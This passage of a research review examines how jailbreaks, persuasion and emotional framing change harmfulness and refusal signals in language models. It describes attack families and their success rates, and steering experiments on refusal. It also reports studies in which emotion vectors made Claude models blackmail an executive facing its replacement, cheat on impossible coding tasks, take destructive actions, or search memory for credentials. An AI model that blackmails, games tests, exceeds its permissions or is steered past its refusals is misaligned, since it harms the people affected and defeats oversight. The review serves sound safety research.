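| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

(The 18.8 for Llama 3 8B is an average of the paper's detailed results. Its summary table gives 35.4, apparently copied from the row for Llama 3.2 3B.)

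Relative to the random vector, removing the harmfulness component reduced the vectors' effect by about 70% in the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half in Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3.2, 20% in Llama 3, and 3% in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that a loss of harm recognition is a central mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only one.

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Subtracting a vector that opposes the harmfulness direction adds harmfulness to the activations, and the same paper shows that adding harmfulness makes Vicuna refuse a question about gardening communities. Subtracting the full vectors could therefore restore refusal even if the attack did not lower the harmfulness signal. The experiment shows which part of the vector stops attacks when subtracted, but the attack may have succeeded through another part.

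Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests is a better test of what the attacks do. This produced harmful answers to 27% to 93% of requests, depending on the attack and model, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. The vectors evidently capture something that makes the attacks work. But the researchers don't report a version of this test with the harmfulness component removed, so it doesn't show that the attacks work by reducing the model's recognition of harm.

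They also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the harmfulness direction during successful attacks. It was lower than for plain requests, most clearly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT. But the size of the drop didn't correspond to how well an attack worked. The two attacks with the largest drops weren't the most successful, and one of them worked on only about a third of requests in Vicuna 13B. Both of those prompts end with harmless text unrelated to the request, so a measurement at the end may mostly reflect that text.

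The 26 attacks mostly use personas, formatting rules, disguised or translated text, and machine-generated suffixes, and none is emotional or persuasive. The happiness control is the only part of the study that involves emotion. Its low similarity to the jailbreak vectors suggests that moving from sad to happy wording doesn't have the same effect as a jailbreak, but it provides little evidence about distress attached to a request.

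### What persuasion does to both signals

Of the techniques for which researchers have measured harm recognition, persuasion is the most similar to emotional framing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues also applied their cluster comparison to attacks. They gave each prompt a harmfulness score at the last instruction token and a refusal score at the last prompt token.

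The attacks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness scores stayed high for only some of them. The paper's abstract says that "certain" methods reduce refusal without suppressing harm recognition. The mixed scores don't support the broader claim in the conference slides for the same work, that models identify the jailbreak prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse them.

Zhao and colleagues then used the harmfulness clusters as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. They report that it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8%. The persuasive wording therefore disguised most of the requests from Llama Guard 3, but Qwen2's own activations still placed most of them with the harmful ones.

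A partial loss of harm recognition could still explain why Qwen2 complied with those prompts, but a complete loss can't. Suppose plain harmful requests have a harmfulness signal of 8, harmless ones have 2, and the detector's threshold is halfway, at 5. A persuasive version with a signal of 5.5 would count as correctly detected, although its signal has fallen nearly half of the way to the harmless level. If refusal depends on the strength of the signal, that drop might be enough to make the model comply. Reporting the signal for the plain and persuasive versions of each request would show whether it weakened.

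The other 25% of prompts are just as ambiguous, because persuasion may have made them register as harmless, or the detector may have misclassified the plain versions too. Emotional appeals could also register as harmless more or less often than the average persuasion prompt.

In the same paper, training a model to accept harmful requests changed its answers but had little effect on how it represented the requests' harmfulness, which suggests that harm recognition is harder to shift than refusal. The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. An emotional story could therefore lower the model's estimate of a particular kind of harm, such as a privacy violation, with little change along a general harmfulness direction, so a study would do better to compute a separate direction for each category it tests.

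### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ball and colleagues conclude that attacks lower harm recognition, while Zhao and colleagues conclude that some attacks lower refusal but leave harm recognition intact. Part of this disagreement is probably about terminology. Ball's team computed their harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. They point out that Arditi and colleagues had linked activations on the markers at that position to the decision to refuse. If Ball's team measured on such a marker, their "harmfulness" direction may be close to what Zhao's team call the refusal direction, and both teams may have measured a drop in the same signal.

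Ball's team anticipated this and computed a second direction by averaging over all the tokens of each instruction. Successful attacks still lowered activation along this direction, but by less than along the first in every model except MPT. So the choice of token seems to explain only part of the fall. The rest could come from a real loss of harm recognition or from refusal information that remained in the average.

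JailbreakScope has the same ambiguity. Its probes separate harmful from safe requests with about 99% accuracy, and He and colleagues say that attacks the probes classify as safe deceive the model's "harmfulness perception". But they trained the probes on activations at the last prompt token, where Zhao's team found that activations group by refusal. When He's team converted two of the three probe directions they tried into words, the results included "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "Sorry" and "cannot" at the other. They take this as confirmation that the directions concern safety, but these words express agreement and refusal, so the probes may well be predicting whether the model will comply or refuse.

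Another reason to distrust harmfulness measurements at the last template tokens is that activations there vary in few dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports about 9 to 15 effective dimensions at that point in four recent models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary words in the three models with a reported figure. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap considerably. In OLMo 3, known moral directions overlapped with one another less than the study's random baseline did. A low harmfulness reading at these tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped representing harm.

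### Personas, rewrites and code

Chua and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each signal at its own token. In their comparison of successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, personas lowered only the refusal signal, rewording lowered only the harmfulness signal, and computer code lowered both. The drop from rewording was large enough that requests repeatedly revised by a second model had a harmfulness signal below zero. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

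JailbreakScope tests the same rewording attack. In Llama 2 7B, its probes classified the reworded prompts as harmful by the final layers, and the attack was one of two that did not weaken the refusal head. If the probes measure refusal, this study and the previous one, which used different models and methods, both suggest that rewording can leave the refusal signal in place.

In that case, the loss of harm recognition can't have caused compliance by lowering the refusal signal, which is what the simple chain from harmfulness to refusal requires. Part of the reason may be that Chua's team took these measurements at layer 27, well after the layers that seem to determine whether this model refuses. The harmfulness signal there may differ from the one that influenced the decision.

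None of the three attacks was emotional. Chua's team did run a persuasion attack, which succeeded on 65.5% of requests in Llama 3.1 8B and was the most effective of the four attacks in their main comparison. They report only its success rate, not the two signals.

Their results still hint at how different kinds of emotional framing might work. The fearful and compassionate rewrites that Panda and Rai tested change the request itself, so they are most like the rewording attack and may lower the harmfulness signal. The frightening first-person scenes in the system prompt are more like a persona, and might lower the refusal signal without lowering the harmfulness signal. Both analogies are loose, particularly because Chua's team plotted only attacks that had worked.

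A plea or a stated feeling added to an unchanged request is unlike any of these attacks. It leaves the harmful words in place and gives little evidence that the request is safer. A sympathetic reason, such as the dog in the car, could more plausibly change the model's harm recognition, because it is evidence about what the user intends.

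## Can the answer change while both signals stay the same?

It can, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The same request with the same internal signals can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Emotional framing could have a similar effect if it made the opening words of a refusal less likely without changing either signal. In the most detailed account of this effect, emotion shifts the odds of words such as "can't" and "sorry". Steering a model along emotional directions changes how often it refuses, but the evidence that this works through those words is weak. Nobody has shown that an emotional request changes an answer this way.

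### Different answers from the same signals

Software either takes the model's most probable next token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the tokens' scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose a model has only two openings to choose from, and the refusing one has a score 3 higher than the other. When drawing at random, the software picks the refusal 95% of the time at temperature 1 and 82% at temperature 2.

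Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how much random sampling changes refusals in seven models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 12B. They first recorded which of 2,650 requests each model refused when it always took the most probable token. At temperature 2, the models still refused those requests 91.9% of the time on average. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten random answers was a coherent non-refusal. Researchers measure both signals on the prompt, before sampling begins, so the signals were the same for all ten answers. A study that compares one random answer with a plea to one without could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the plea.

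For framing to have an effect of its own, it would have to change the scores. Let $w_{\text{ref}}$ and $w_{\text{comp}}$ be the vectors that the model uses to score a refusing and a complying word. Leaving out a final rescaling step, the refusing word leads by

$$(w_{\text{ref}} - w_{\text{comp}})\cdot x,$$

where $x$ is the final activation. If framing moves the activation by $\delta$, this lead changes by $(w_{\text{ref}} - w_{\text{comp}})\cdot\delta$, while the refusal signal changes by $\hat{r}\cdot\delta$. The two changes can differ. With two-number activations, let $\hat{r}$ be (1, 0) and the difference between the word vectors be (0.6, 0.8). If framing moves the activation from (5, 0) to (5, −5), the refusal signal stays at 5, but the refusing word's lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 1.

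### Why the opening words matter

Small changes in these scores could greatly change the answer, because its first few words often determine the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave older chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

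The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer already began with an apology and "I cannot". For the equivalent version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When the safety-trained models' answers already began with a few words of a harmful reply, their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

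The probability of a stock refusal opening does not fully determine whether a model refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that about 88% of refusals in Llama 3.2 3B open with "I can't". But when one refused and one answered request are picked at random, the refused one has the higher probability of "I can't" only 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Training can also move the decision away from the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the user's intent before answering. The trained model differed from the untrained one throughout the assessment, and most near the point where it stated a decision. To change the answer in such a model, emotion would probably have to affect the assessment, because changing the odds of "I can't" afterwards would come too late.

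### How to find emotional axes in a model

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for both scales inside Llama 3.1 8B. They started with 211,225 texts labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept only the texts with a single emotion label. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for neutral texts from the average for each emotion, which gave 27 emotion vectors.

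They also asked the model to rate the name of each emotion from −1 to 1 on both scales. Fear, for example, got −0.70 for valence and 0.80 for arousal. Next, they subtracted the average of the 27 vectors from each one and found the main directions $U$ along which they varied. With $Z$ for the vectors' coordinates along those directions and $y$ for the arousal ratings (also centred), the arousal axis $d$ comes from

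$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \lVert Z\beta - y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2, \qquad d = \frac{U\hat{\beta}}{\lVert U\hat{\beta}\rVert}.$$

The term with $\lambda$ discourages large weights. They fitted the valence axis in the same way and made the two axes perpendicular.

The emotions' positions along the axes correlated with the model's ratings at up to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. This is a weak test because the same 27 ratings were used to fit the axes. A better test used 44,728 English words rated by people. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, at the best layer for each. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

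The low end of the arousal axis is also questionable. Only two of the 27 emotions, sadness and disappointment, got negative arousal ratings, and relief got zero. "Low arousal" in this study may therefore be closer to dejection than to calm, which would make it less surprising if it brings out words like "can't".

### Steering arousal changes refusal

To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the axis to the activations at every layer and token. The table shows the results for Llama on HarmBench's harmful requests.

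| Steering strength (arousal) | Change in first-token refusal score | Probability of a refusing first word (%) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| −0.10 | +1.89 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| 0 | – | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| +0.10 | −2.18 | 86.0 | 82.5 |
| +0.30 | −5.63 | 65.4 | 59.5 |

Random directions moved refusal by no more than two or three points. Harmless requests showed the same pattern, with refusal on XSTest rising from 8% to 86% at strength −0.45. Valence had weaker and less regular effects. Moderate reductions in valence raised HarmBench refusal to as much as 94%, but a reduction of 0.45 cut it to 30%.

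A fall of 5.63 divides the odds of a refusing word over a complying one by about 280. If every request had started at the average probability of 89.6%, the probability of refusing words would have fallen to roughly 3%, not 65%. Most requests must have started with scores high enough that they could lose 5.63 and still get a refusal.

Very strong steering also produces broken text, which isn't a refusal and could be miscounted as compliance. At strength 0.45, Llama's refusal rate on HarmBench fell to about 5%. Sun and colleagues report less than 2% broken text at strengths up to 0.20, but they give no figure for 0.30 or 0.45.

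The Qwen models need stronger steering because their activations are larger. At strength 3.0, refusal fell from 89.5% to 67.0% in both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. In the 8B model, the share of broken text rose from 2.0% to 17.0%, which could account for up to two-thirds of the fall in refusal. In the 14B model, that share was only 0.5%, so its result is the best evidence that this kind of steering makes a model less likely to refuse.

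### Does the effect come from the words themselves?

Sun and colleagues attribute their results to what they call lexical mediation. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers, while "Here" appeared in 19.1% of the compliant ones. The researchers took the vectors that the model uses to score such words and projected them onto the valence and arousal axes. Refusal words averaged −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while compliance words averaged +0.012 and about zero. Pushing activations towards higher valence or arousal should therefore favour compliance words directly, much as emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude raise the scores of related words.

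These positions fit the steering results poorly. The two groups of words differ about three times as much in valence (0.023) as in arousal (0.007), so valence should have had the stronger effect on refusal, but arousal did. The paper also reports an angle of 256 degrees for the difference between the groups, which would make it mostly a difference in arousal, but the paper's own averages give about 197 degrees.

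The direct effect also looks far too small to explain the measured change of 5.63 in the gap between refusing and complying words. If the positions are ordinary projections, steering by 0.30 along the arousal axis would directly change that gap by about 0.30 × 0.007 = 0.002. Even if steering at all 32 layers counted in full, the total would be about 0.07. The final rescaling step could enlarge this, but probably not eighty-fold, so most of the effect must come from how later layers respond to the steering.

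To test their account, the researchers fixed the scores of 21 refusing and complying words at their unsteered values throughout the answer. Refusal on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. The researchers conclude that shifts in the probabilities of the refusing and complying words are "constitutive" of refusal.

But those figures come from a model with no steering, so fixing a score at the value it would have had anyway should change nothing. The fixed values must have differed from the model's own, perhaps because they came from another point in the answer, but the paper doesn't explain this. Refusals consist largely of refusing words, so it isn't surprising that interfering with those words prevents refusals. This result doesn't show that emotion acts through them.

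Steering had a larger effect on refusal when the 21 words were fixed. Lowering arousal by 0.10 normally raised refusal from 86.5% to 90.0%, a 1.4-fold increase in the odds. With the words fixed, the same steering raised it from 26.0% to 44.0%, a 2.2-fold increase. If steering worked through those words, fixing them should have removed its effect. Steering could have acted on other refusing words, which would support a broader version of the account, or on something else.

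Many parts of the model also appear to contribute. Removing the 500 MLP units that most directly promote refusing words lowered refusal by only about five points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that steering might work through attention or planning as well as word probabilities.

### Emotional text and the problem of joy

Steering changes activations directly, and an emotional request may not change them in the same way. So the researchers also put 15 negative sentences, adapted from the EmotionPrompt research, before 750 requests. Examples include statements that the model's career is ruined or that a friend has died. All 15 moved activations towards lower valence and arousal, and all raised the refusal rate. The largest increase was 30 percentage points, from a baseline of 34%.

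This agrees with the steering results, but the movement along the axes may not have caused the refusals. In the case with the largest effect, activations moved by 0.11 along valence and 0.07 along arousal. Steering needed much higher strengths to change refusal that much, even though it repeated the push at every layer. If the two sets of numbers use the same units, the movement probably explains only part of the rise in refusal. The experiment used only negative sentences, so it didn't test whether cheerful ones would lower refusal.

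The paper's appendix suggests that they might not. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama with individual emotion vectors at strength 0.30, all six that they tested raised refusal on HarmBench:

| Emotion vector | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| *None* | *86.5* |
| Fear | 92.5 |
| Excitement | 93.8 |
| Joy | 95.5 |
| Anger | 97.5 |
| Disgust | 98.0 |
| Sadness | 98.5 |

The model had rated joy at 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so on the lexical account joy should have made refusal less likely. The paper notes the reversal but doesn't really explain it.

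A likely reason is that each emotion vector comes from comparing emotional texts with neutral ones, so it includes whatever emotional texts have in common. Subtracting the average vector before fitting the axes removes this shared part, so the axes only capture differences between emotions. An emotional request would still contain the shared part, and if that part promotes refusal, any strong emotion could make a model more cautious.

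This would also fit the results for distress. Miao and colleagues define distress as unpleasant and activated, and found that it raised refusal of harmless requests. Higher arousal alone should have lowered refusal, but low valence could still explain the rise under the lexical account.

### A separate mechanism, or refusal suppression at a later layer?

The refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to both emotional axes. In Llama, it makes an angle of 86.5 degrees with the plane that contains them. Its coordinates in that plane are −0.058 for valence and −0.021 for arousal. This projection is about three times as long as a random direction's would be, but it accounts for only 0.4% of the refusal direction's squared length. Steering arousal by 0.30 therefore moves an activation only about 0.006 towards compliance along the refusal direction at each layer.

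Steering against the refusal direction by 0.30 cut refusal on HarmBench from 86.5% to 2.0%. Arousal steering produced about a third of that drop while shifting the refusal signal only 2% as much. Most of its effect therefore appears to occur downstream of the refusal signal.

But perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for pairs of refusal directions. Steering along the arousal direction at one layer could therefore lower the refusal signal several layers later. Sun and colleagues don't report the refusal signal under arousal steering, and they didn't measure the harmfulness signal. If the refusal signal fell, and restoring it brought refusal back, their result would be an example of refusal suppression.

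The refusal direction strongly affects a response's opening words. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating this direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni changed the first-token refusal score by 7.10, while ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02. A shift in the odds of "I can't" alone therefore doesn't show that a separate lexical mechanism exists. The paper also warns that control over these scores doesn't guarantee control over full answers.

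In late layers, a refusal signal may be little more than the odds of particular words. Kazei took a direction that makes Qwen3 1.7B decline factual questions and checked which tokens it favours. The top ten were all forms of "as", and the next was "there", the second most common opening when the model declines. This direction is for saying "I don't know", so the direction for refusing harmful requests may differ. But if the two are similar, the same change in the odds of opening words would count as refusal suppression when researchers measure a late layer, and as downstream change when they measure a middle layer where the signal hasn't moved.

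Showing that a change happens downstream of the refusal signal therefore requires evidence that the signal stayed the same at every layer where it still influences the decision. The same requirement applies to the part of the first-token shift that Miao and colleagues could not reverse.

### Recognising harm too late

The signals can also lose their influence once the model has started to answer. Chua and colleagues measured this by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They used ablation to obtain harmful answers, then compared these with harmless answers to get a harmfulness direction for the answer, and with refusals to get a refusal direction.

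In Llama 3.1 8B, both signals recovered during the answer after the persona and rewording attacks, but only partly after attacks hidden in computer code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm in its own answer too late to change it. This is plausible because the opening words of an answer strongly constrain the rest.

The measurement method may account for some of the recovery. The plots show only the token with the strongest signal for each attack, so they show peaks rather than typical values. The harmfulness direction compares harmful text with harmless text, so a high reading may only reflect the words the model has already written. Harmful answers also score high on a direction meant to separate refusals from harmful answers, which is odd. The overlap between the two answer directions might explain this in Qwen 2.5 7B, where their cosine was 0.69 at layer 27, but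 in Llama the cosine was only 0.27.

They also trained models to activate harmfulness and refusal together, in both the prompt and the answer. The success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 65.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 72.8% to 4.0% in Qwen. Training on examples of refusals without linking the signals reduced the rate to 3.7% in Llama and 27.5% in Qwen, so the link added little in Llama but much more in Qwen. Linking the signals only in the answer reduced the average success rate across attacks about as much as linking them in both places, so training can make a signal that appears during the answer useful.

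A plea that changed only the opening words could produce the same pattern, so strong signals during the answer don't show whether the plea suppressed the refusal signal or changed something downstream.

### When the answer must be a single letter

Requiring a one-letter answer seems like an ideal way to produce downstream change, because it leaves no room for "I can't". Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues tried this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), using 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question both in open form and with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama usually refused in open form.

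The instruction seems to cause most of this. Llama's refusals start with "I" 99.5% of the time. For questions that Llama usually refused, adding the instruction to the multiple-choice version cut the probability that the answer would start with "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling Llama only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52.

In Llama, the refusal signal was weaker when the questions were multiple-choice. At layer 11, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused and about 0.035 for their multiple-choice versions, close to the score of about 0.03 for harmless requests. Among the open questions, the signal was higher for those the model refused more often, but this difference disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. In Qwen, the differences were small and based on few refused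 questions.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Some competition is likely, but it can't explain the low refusal signal at layer 11. The letter became probable only at layers 15 to 18, and the disabled heads were in layers 24 to 31, so both came too late to affect layer 11.

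So a change that seems to affect only the form of the answer can come with a much lower refusal signal. The multiple-choice prompts also added four options, and the researchers didn't test which part of the prompt lowered the signal. They didn't measure the harmfulness signal either. Still, the refusal signal may depend partly on what kind of answer the model is about to give. If so, an emotional request that invites comfort or reassurance could also lower it, even if the only visible effect were that the answer opened differently.

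## Do the model's own emotion representations drive the change?

A model's emotion representations might drive the change, but nobody has shown that a user's emotion affects the refusal signal through them. Several models contain directions that correspond to emotions, and steering along them changes how often a model blackmails, cheats, flatters or takes destructive actions. Little of this evidence concerns refusal. Emotional conversations also move models away from their usual assistant persona, but the experiments that connect this drift to harmful answers used role-play rather than distress.

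### The user's emotion and the model's conduct

When a user writes that everything is terrible, the model has to represent sadness to reply sensibly. That representation is about the user, and it may not affect whether the model carries out a request. A different emotion representation might change the model's own conduct, making it hastier or more cautious. Here, "the model's own" means only that the representation affects the model's conduct, not that the model feels anything.

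In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 of Llama 3.2 3B identified the user's emotion in 63.6% of held-out cases, and emotional words received 1.89 times as much attention as other words. But in 77% of examples, the reply matched the user's emotion less closely than the user's message did, with the largest drops for angry and furious users. Detecting distress in a prompt with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the distress affects the model's behavior.

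### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

The best evidence that emotion representations affect behavior comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. An emotion vector is the activation pattern typical of the stories about one emotion. In a large collection of other documents, each vector activated most strongly on passages about the matching emotion.

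A vector that responded only to emotional words could pass that test, so the researchers also used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector less active.

The same vector can represent the emotions of different parties in a conversation. In a test where Claude plays a company's email assistant, the "desperate" vector activated when the model read an executive's desperate emails, and again when it reasoned about its own situation. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning they track the emotion most relevant to the current or next words rather than a lasting state. A high "desperate" reading doesn't show whose desperation it represents, though its position gives a little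 evidence. When a user was sad, the "loving" vector activated just before and during the reply, which fits the emotion of the reply better than the user's.

In one case, a user made a harmful request for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income users who spent heavily, and the "angry" vector was active throughout Claude's reasoning. The vector may have contributed to an objection, or it may only accompany the recognition of harm.

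### What steering along emotion vectors changed

The table covers the main steering results. None of them measures how often a model refuses a harmful request.

| Model | Vectors added | Conduct measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot) | Desperate | Blackmail | Rose from 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot) | Calm | Blackmail | Fell from 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desperate | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Rose |
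| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calm | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Fell |
| Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Peaceful, relaxed | Destructive actions | Rose |
| Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Frustration, paranoia | Destructive actions | Fell |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Happy, loving and proud | Agreeing with dubious claims | Rose from about 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Happy, loving and proud | Agreeing with dubious claims | Rose from about 17% |

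In the blackmail test, the model learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail. Other emotion vectors had less predictable effects. Moderately increasing the anger vector made blackmail more common, but increasing it strongly led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common.

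A vector that makes Claude more likely to blackmail someone might not make it more likely to grant a harmful request, because blackmail and cheating are on the model's own initiative, while refusal is a response to a user's request. The researchers also added the vectors artificially, so the results don't show that a desperate user would have the same effect.

Flattery is closer to the question, because a model that agrees too readily may also refuse too little. The last two rows of the table come from a 2026 forum study that used 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, faulty code and similar claims. It confirmed that positive emotions increased agreement, as Anthropic had found in Claude, and tested whether approval-seeking was the real cause. Steering along a "compliance" direction, towards approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, raised agreement to about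 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But in Qwen this direction had a cosine of 0.74 with the positive-emotion direction, so the study removed the part they shared. Steering Qwen along the rest of the compliance direction left agreement at about 18%, while positive emotion with its compliance part removed still increased agreement. The study concludes that the compliance remainder lowers agreement, but 18% is only about two prompts below Qwen's unsteered rate, so it is safer to say that the remainder no longer raised agreement in Qwen. The automatic judge could also label answers as refusals, but the post gives no refusal rates.

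In one model, a sad user activates "loving". In another, "loving" makes the model more agreeable, and in a third, being agreeable makes the model give in to pressure. These effects may not all occur in the same model. Pleasant emotion also doesn't reliably weaken refusal. When Sun and colleagues steered models along the valence axis, refusal didn't change in a consistent direction.

### Unpleasant emotions, caution and refusal

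The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests of the model, comes closest to connecting emotion vectors with refusal. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before that action, and had the model continue while steering it with different vectors. Pleasant, calm vectors made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Unpleasant vectors had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In the unsteered sessions, positive vectors were also more active, and negative ones less active, before a destructive action.

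This would fit the finding that distressed users get more refusals if their distress activates vectors for unpleasant emotions and those vectors make the model more careful. But the experiment measured destructive actions in coding sessions, not refusals, and a model can deliberate longer without becoming more likely to refuse.

A second experiment did end in refusals. In one session, the model had searched a running program's memory for credentials it didn't have. The researchers then steered it with a sparse-autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and decline, although one might expect it to encourage the search. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotation, and that a strong enough connotation engages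 what it calls a "guilt/refusal circuit".

The evidence that emotion is involved comes from the ten emotion vectors closest to this feature, which all represent unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The overlap is small, since a cosine of 0.13 means that any one of those three accounts for about 1.7% of the feature's squared length. The researchers strengthened the feature for unsafe code, not the emotion vectors, so they didn't show that disgust or anger causes refusal. High arousal alone is an unlikely cause, because steering towards it lowered refusal in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

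In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found emotion features in Qwen3 8B by changing only the emotion label assigned in a prompt. They report that steering towards specific emotions made the model safer under attack. A safer answer may be a refusal or a harmless reply, so this result doesn't show whether the refusal signal changed.

### Do other models have the same vectors?

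Other models do have similar emotion vectors, at least in how the vectors relate to each other. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the first part of Anthropic's study in Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories to get $u_e$, then removed what also varied among 40 neutral stories:

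$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k}(u_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

Here the $p_k$ are the main directions of variation among the neutral stories, with enough included to explain half of that variation. The main axis along which the 171 vectors differed correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Arousal replicated less well, with correlations of up to 0.45 and 0.41 when Gemma had written the stories but only 0.17 and 0.21 when Apertus had, compared with 0.66 in Claude. The choice of stories evidently affects which emotions the vectors can distinguish.

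The two models also differed in where the pleasantness axis appeared. In Apertus, it was absent from the first half of the network and emerged at about layer 18 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked early and then faded, almost disappearing by layer 18 of 42 with one set of stories. Within a model, the axis also pointed in different directions at different layers, so a vector found at one layer may not measure the same thing at another.

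Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer the models or test refusal, so their replication supports the findings about geometry but not those about behavior. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a similar replication in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no assistant training. This fits Anthropic's view that the vectors come from pretraining and that later training changes how they activate. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B that responded to changes in a number, as Claude's had. Many of the refusal experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could measure emotion and refusal directions in the same model.

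### Emotions or situations?

Steering shows that an emotion vector affects the model's behavior, but not that the vector represents the emotion it is named after. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these vectors may capture part of how the model represents its situation, rather than the emotion itself. Stories about desperate people are usually also about people running out of options, so a vector computed from them would capture both the desperation and the lack of options.

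Suppose that "running out of options" has its own direction, with a cosine of 0.6 to the "desperate" vector. Steering 10 units along "desperate" then also moves the activation 6 units along "running out of options". If the model cheats, the experiment doesn't show which of the two directions caused it.

Peiris points to several results that fit this reading. "Paranoia" is an emotional state and "perfectionist" a personality trait, yet both made Claude Mythos Preview more careful, as one would expect if both put the model in a situation that calls for caution. Desperation increased cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other unpleasant emotions reduced destructive actions in Mythos Preview. These results are hard to reconcile if unpleasant emotion has one general effect, but easier if the two tests involve different situations. When Mythos Preview attempted an impossible proof, the "hopeful"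 and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect one. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors tracked whether the model had a way forward.

Anthropic has good replies to some of these objections. Different unpleasant emotions can have different effects, and one would expect someone who believes a wrong proof is right to be satisfied with it. Peiris also objects that steering towards desperation sometimes produced composed, methodical cheating, with no desperate language. But Anthropic claims only that the vectors influence behavior, and it reports the same result as evidence that they can do so without any visible sign in the text.

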